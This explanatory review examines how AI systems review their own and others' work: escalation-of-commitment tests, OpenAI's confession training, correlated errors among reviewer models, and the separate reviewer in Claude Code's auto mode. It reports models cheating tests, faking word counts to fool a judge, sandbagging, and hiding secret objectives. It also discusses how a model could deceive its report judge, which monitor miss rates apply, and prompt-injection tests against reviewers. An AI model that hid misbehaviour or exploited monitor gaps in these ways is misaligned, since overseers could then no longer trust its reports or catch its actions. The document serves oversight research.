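*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) tests whether a model defends an investment, which is a larger commitment than an earlier answer. OpenAI's o4-mini did a version of Staw's investment task. The model put $10 million into one of two company divisions, learned how that division had performed over the next five years, and divided a further $20 million between the two. In the comparison condition, a predecessor had made the first investment. The figures below are the average amounts that went to the division that had received the original money.

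| Result of first investment | Model made it | Predecessor made it |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | $4.65 million | $5.18 million |
| Good | $14.41 million | $14.19 million |

Staw's students invested the most when a division they had chosen themselves was failing, but o4-mini invested the least in that case. When a division was failing, responsibility for the original choice slightly reduced the amount o4-mini gave it. One reason for caution is that Staw's study is famous, and the model may have learned from descriptions of it what a sensible manager should do.

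The same paper also reports strong escalation, and its abstract gives this equal prominence. When two copies of the model discussed the second investment as equals, they escalated in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one was in charge and the other only advised. In another test, the model played a finance executive who had championed a failing division for over 20 years, and gave that division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget.

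Neither result shows that responsibility was the cause. The discussions had no condition in which someone else had made the first investment. Their figures are also inconsistent, since the average shares reported for the two groups imply 73% overall, but the paper reports 49%. The executive test had no comparison group, only an assumed neutral share of 50%. The executive the model played also held stock options tied to the failing division and faced a divorce and college fees. The model could therefore have favoured the division for financial reasons, and it had not made the earlier decisions itself.

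The investment task therefore gives no good evidence that a model escalates because it made the first decision. This conflicts less with Kumaran and colleagues' findings than it seems to, because the investment task provided clear evidence in the form of five years of poor results, whereas their model had only its own uncertain knowledge of latitudes or an adviser's word. Earlier verdicts may matter most when the evidence is inconclusive. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) summarises work by Temkit that gives some support for this. Across 12 models, the positive or negative tone of earlier turns shifted later judgments of the same item, mostly where the model was uncertain.

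### Approval without authorship

Nobody seems to have tested a language model that approved an earlier step written by someone else and then had to flag a fault in what followed. Companies that use one model to review every stage of a project will routinely put it in this position.

Some existing work comes close to testing the effect of prior endorsement. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) uses a prompt that shows a judge its earlier choice between two answers, along with an analysis of possible biases, and asks it to decide again. The judge wrote neither answer, but it reconsiders the same question instead of looking for a fault in later work. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes a past decision, attributed either to the model or to another actor, then adds evidence against it and asks whether the model would change it. But the model is only told that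 it made the decision, and Khullar and colleagues' results suggest that telling a model this may have little effect.

A proper test also has to control for the effect of approval from any source. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* cites a finding by Kapetanovic and colleagues that an earlier score for the same item anchors a judge's new score. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two judges with access to a database both confirmed that all 200 rows had been transferred correctly, but the one that had also received a false warning from a supposed expert still judged the transfer a failure. If an outside verdict can sway a judge in this way, a model that misses a fault after approving a design might also have missed it if someone else had approved the design.

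The experiment could begin with designs by human engineers, some with a known flaw. The model reviews each design, and the researchers keep those it approves. They then show it the finished system and ask it to report any problems. The researchers should keep the design and the finished system fixed and change only the record of the approval. In one version, the model's approval stays in its own earlier turn. In another, the same words appear as another reviewer's approval. In a third, the model has summarised the design without judging it. Comparing approved designs with rejected ones would not work, because the model may have approved the flawed ones because it did not understand the flaw, and would then miss the resulting fault for the same reason.

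Each system should also contain a second fault, introduced after the design stage. If the model is defending its approval, it should miss mainly the design faults. If approval makes it more lenient in general, it should miss more faults of both kinds. The invented results below would support the first explanation.

| Before the check | Flags faults from the design | Flags faults introduced later |
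|---|---|---|
| Model summarised the design | 80% | 80% |
| Another reviewer approved it | 74% | 80% |
| Model approved it | 62% | 79% |

Here a favourable verdict from anybody lowers recall on faults from the design by 6 percentage points, and recall falls another 12 points when the verdict is the model's own. The test would also need to include systems without faults, so that researchers could compare the versions at the same rate of false alarms. If each version had a separate set of systems, about 200 faulty systems per set would give a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in recall from 90% to 80%. Showing every version the same systems should require fewer.

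## Self-reports and separate reviewers for AI agents

A company that wants to hear about problems with an AI agent's actions can ask the agent or give the actions to a separate reviewer. Asking the agent takes little extra work, but it usually means asking a follow-up question in the same conversation, and Khullar and colleagues found that models were lenient towards their own work in that format.

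### OpenAI's confessions

In December 2025 OpenAI presented a method it calls confessions, which it tested on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. The model answers a user as usual and is then prompted to report on its answer. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the research, the model has to list the instructions and constraints that the answer should have met, including unstated ones, assess how well the answer met them, and note anything ambiguous or uncertain.

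OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs so that the model produces more of them. An answer earns its reward for a mixture of qualities such as correctness, style and helpfulness, and a model can learn to write answers that merely look good to whatever scores them. The model's self-report earns a separate reward for honesty alone. A model that cheats to pass a programming test keeps its reward for passing and can earn another by admitting that it cheated. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, 25% of training included these reports, and another language model judged their accuracy.

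A model could also learn to deceive the judge of its reports. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty is easier than deception. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming problem and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, it will earn more reward by cheating. A false report about the cheating might also fool its judge half the time, but the model can support an admission by pointing to the code that cheats. If the judge accepts such admissions more than half the time, honest reports earn more reward than false ones.

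The OpenAI researchers tested this with a judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences of exact lengths, and it learned to put false word counts after them. The judge became worse at spotting failures in the answers during training. The same judge also scored the model's self-reports, yet their accuracy on these failures rose to nearly 100%.

The argument is weaker for faults that are hard to demonstrate. One commenter on the method imagined a model that has subtly tampered with a measurement, and a judge with a 0.1% chance of noticing but a 5% chance of misunderstanding an admission and marking it inaccurate. The model would earn more by staying silent, unless the penalty for an omission were over 50 times the loss from a misunderstood admission. A member of the OpenAI team replied that they were working on a heavy penalty for omissions and on giving the judge more computing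 time than the model.

### How often the model admitted misconduct

In 11 of OpenAI's 12 evaluations, the model admitted its misbehaviour at least half the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests „Confessions“ to uncover hidden AI misbehavior* reports a false-negative rate of 4.4%, where a false negative means that the model broke a rule and then hid it. This seems to be a share of all the tests, including those in which the model behaved well, rather than a share of the tests in which it misbehaved. In that case, the model would have hidden about 9% of its misbehaviour if it misbehaved in half the tests, and 22% if it misbehaved in a fifth of them.

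*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* gives enough detail to calculate recall for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Its figures combine five evaluations.

| | Model admitted a hallucination | Model did not |
|---|---|---|
| Answer contained one | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Answer did not | 11.0% | 42.2% |

(The breakdown omits the remaining 4.7% of cases.) In these cases the model admitted 93% of its hallucinations, but it also confessed to a hallucination in 21% of the answers that had none. Some of the high recall may therefore come from a general tendency to confess.

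The reports failed mostly when the model was confused about what it had done or what the instructions required. ML Safety Newsletter attributes every observed failure to confusion rather than deliberate concealment. Honesty training cannot make a model report an error that it doesn't recognise. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer the report's questions honestly and still leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

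They also compared reports from before and after a newer round of training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, the trained model more often connected the misbehaviour to an instruction it had broken, instead of saying it was unsure. The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly, where the trained model often admitted giving wrong answers but did not explain that it had done so to avoid a consequence of scoring well. All these results come from OpenAI's own tests.

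### Do models go easier on themselves?

The confession tests used the model's own answers, so the figures already include any leniency the model has towards itself. They do not show how large it is, because nobody asked the model for the same report on someone else's answers.

In the online discussion of Khullar and colleagues' findings, a commenter who uses the follow-up format for confessions asked whether models rate their own actions as less suspicious than other models' actions. He also proposed a way to allow for differences between the models. In the invented example below, models A and B rate how suspicious each other's actions are on a ten-point scale.

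| Reviewer | A's actions | B's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 4 |
| Model B | 4 | 2 |

The average rating is 3 when the models review themselves and 4 when they review each other. Each model appears once as reviewer and once as author in both averages, so a strict reviewer or a careless author affects them equally. The one-point difference is therefore the models' leniency toward their own actions, even though model A seems fair and model B may be right that its own actions are safer.

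The researchers replied with a chart of how models had rated one another's code. The commenter concluded that the answer was "a straightforward 'Yes'" and said he was somewhat surprised. The models had shown little leniency towards their own code in a fresh context, but were more lenient when the code was in their own turn.

He also noticed that most models rated GPT-5's code no higher than that of the much smaller GPT-5-nano, and sometimes lower, and wondered whether the models were poor judges. This is a reason not to trust the exact size of the increase in leniency towards their own code, but it doesn't explain the increase. The models in the chart had no confession training, so the chart doesn't show whether that training would have removed the leniency.

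### Could honesty training offset the leniency?

Training could plausibly help if the leniency is a habit of continuing as though earlier turns were sound. Confession training gives the model many examples of admitting that its previous answer was bad. In *Self-Correction Bench*, fine-tuning on similar examples greatly reduced models' blind spot for their own errors.

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, found that such a habit can spread far beyond the training examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which the assistant answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether the answer was correct. They then gave the model long tasks with a second objective, such as booking only one airline's flights even though those flights cost far more, and told it to keep that objective secret.

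When the researchers asked about hidden objectives afterwards, the original model always denied having one. The fine-tuned model almost always admitted having one, and made false admissions in at most 1% of cases where it had none. Fine-tuning raised the F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives admitted with the share of admissions that are true, from 0 to 0.98. The fine-tuned model less often admitted its behavior when asked whether it had done anything harmful. Li and colleagues suspect that earlier training makes models avoid describing themselves as harmful, though some of the objectives were also not obviously harmful.

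The secret objective was written in the model's instructions, so the model didn't have to discover anything. The experiment therefore shows that training can make a model report what it knows, but not that training makes it better at noticing faults. The same limit applies to *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), which tested models that made statements they believed to be false. Of the remedies it studied, prompts that encouraged honesty and fine-tuning on general examples against deception worked best.

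To test whether honesty training offsets a model's leniency towards itself, researchers could show the model the same faulty answers in its own turn and as outside material, before and after the training. Suppose it first reports 60% of the faults in its own turn and 80% of those in outside material. If training raises these figures to 75% and 95%, the model reports more faults in both, but the gap is still 20 points and it is just as lenient towards itself. If they rise to 88% and 90%, the gap is 2 points and the leniency has almost gone. The test would again need to include sound answers, to count false confessions.

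Barak and colleagues want to run a related comparison between a model's reports on its own answers and its reports on another model's. They suggest that a model might have an advantage when reporting on its own answers, because if it reports in the same conversation, it can draw on the internal calculations behind its answer, including some that never appeared in its written reasoning. This advantage could partly or wholly make up for any leniency. They had not yet run the comparison as of January 2026.

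### What a fresh context removes

Khullar and colleagues consider the leniency they found relatively easy to avoid by moving the transcript and the action into a new context. The new context no longer implies that the model took the action itself, and a developer can also leave out the reasoning that led to the action. But the reviewer is still the same model and will overlook any danger that its training did not teach it to recognise. In Song's small test with Claude Opus 4.6, a review in a fresh session found no more of the planted errors than a single review in the original session.

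Reviewing in a new context also takes more computation. A language model stores intermediate results for the text it has already processed, and a follow-up question can reuse them. If an agent's session has reached 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), a 200-token question adds little work, but a reviewer in a new context has to process all 100,200 tokens. A developer can save money by showing the reviewer only the latest action, but the reviewer may not know why the agent took it. For example, a command to delete a folder looks alarming to a reviewer who doesn't know that the agent created the folder earlier for testing.

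### When another model makes the same mistakes

A different model does not see the action as its own and may know things the agent doesn't. How much this helps depends on how far their mistakes overlap. Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of harmful actions, and a flag from either is enough to stop one. If their misses are independent, both will miss 4%. If the misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

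0.2² + ρ × 0.2 × 0.8.

If the two reviewers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, 12% of harmful actions get past both. Out of every 100 harmful actions, the first reviewer misses 20, and the second catches only 8 of those.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of this overlap. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

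similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two independent models that each answer 80% of five-option questions correctly would both be right 64% of the time and choose the same wrong option 1% of the time, so they would agree on 65% of questions by chance. If two models with this accuracy actually agree on 79% of the questions, their similarity is (0.79 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or 0.4. The full measure uses the probabilities the models give to each option, not just their final choices.

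Goel and colleagues then asked nine models to judge, without an answer key, whether 39 models' answers to 8,707 difficult questions were correct. Judges accepted more answers from models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1-70B, although the smaller Qwen model was right less often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41%, compared with 51% for the Llama model).

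This could happen even if the judges did not favour related models, because a judge without an answer key has to rely on its own answer and will tend to accept a wrong one that it would also have given. If a company gives the review to another model from the same family, that model may therefore miss many of the errors the original would miss, in addition to any bias it has towards related models.

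Choosing a reviewer from a different developer should help, but perhaps less as models improve. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more similar as their capabilities increased. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that errors overlap more between accurate models, and between models that share a developer or a base architecture. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from different companies, had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. However, forecasting differs from checking an agent's actions, and an unexpected event can make every forecaster wrong at once.

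### Claude Code's separate reviewer

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users to approve most commands and file changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and that many stopped paying close attention. In auto mode, a separate model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the version described there) reviews actions instead. Low-risk actions, such as reading files or editing them within the project, skip this review.

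The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the reviewer with a plausible excuse. It removed the results because they may contain text that outsiders wrote to manipulate a model. When Anthropic tried including both, the reviewer did worse on a test of overreaching actions. A version that saw only the commands missed the fewest dangerous actions but also blocked things that users had clearly asked for.

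Because of these omissions, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. Context can also disappear when one agent gives part of a task to another. The second agent receives its instructions as if they came from a user, so everything it does may seem authorised. Anthropic therefore has the reviewer check the task at the handover, when the reviewer can still compare it with the user's request.

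Each review has up to two stages. A fast filter makes a yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the same model reasons about the action before deciding. Anthropic measured the following error rates itself.

| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (10,000 actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions missed (52 actions) | 6.6% | 17% |
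| Invented attempts to leak data missed (1,000 actions) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but also lets more of the dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for everyday use because it comes from real sessions. It is based on only 52 actions, though, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action.

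In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode's reviewer with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom received one clearly dangerous request during a coding session. The testers stopped 13.6% of these requests and the reviewer stopped 89%. Testers stopped only 6 requests that the reviewer missed, and both missed 110. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little at stake, so people protecting their own code might do better.

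Outside organisations ran two further tests, though Anthropic published the results. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the reviewer with artificial attacks. After Anthropic improved the reviewer, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had shared some of these attacks with Anthropic, but the reviewer also improved on a set that Anthropic had never seen.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether hidden instructions in outside material could make an agent do harm. None of the 720 attempts against each of three Claude models succeeded in auto mode, but the average success rate without the reviewer was only 0.09%, so there were almost no successful attacks for it to prevent. The test provides more evidence about a similar reviewer in OpenAI's Codex. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the agent, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with automatic review.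 OpenAI has since released a new version of that reviewer.

None of these tests compares a separate reviewer with an agent that reviews itself in the same conversation, so they don't show how much of the benefit comes from separation. Anthropic's reviewer was also a Claude model, and neither article tests whether another company's model would catch more of Claude's mistakes. A company can use both methods. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) found that trained self-reports and separate monitors each caught cases the other missed.
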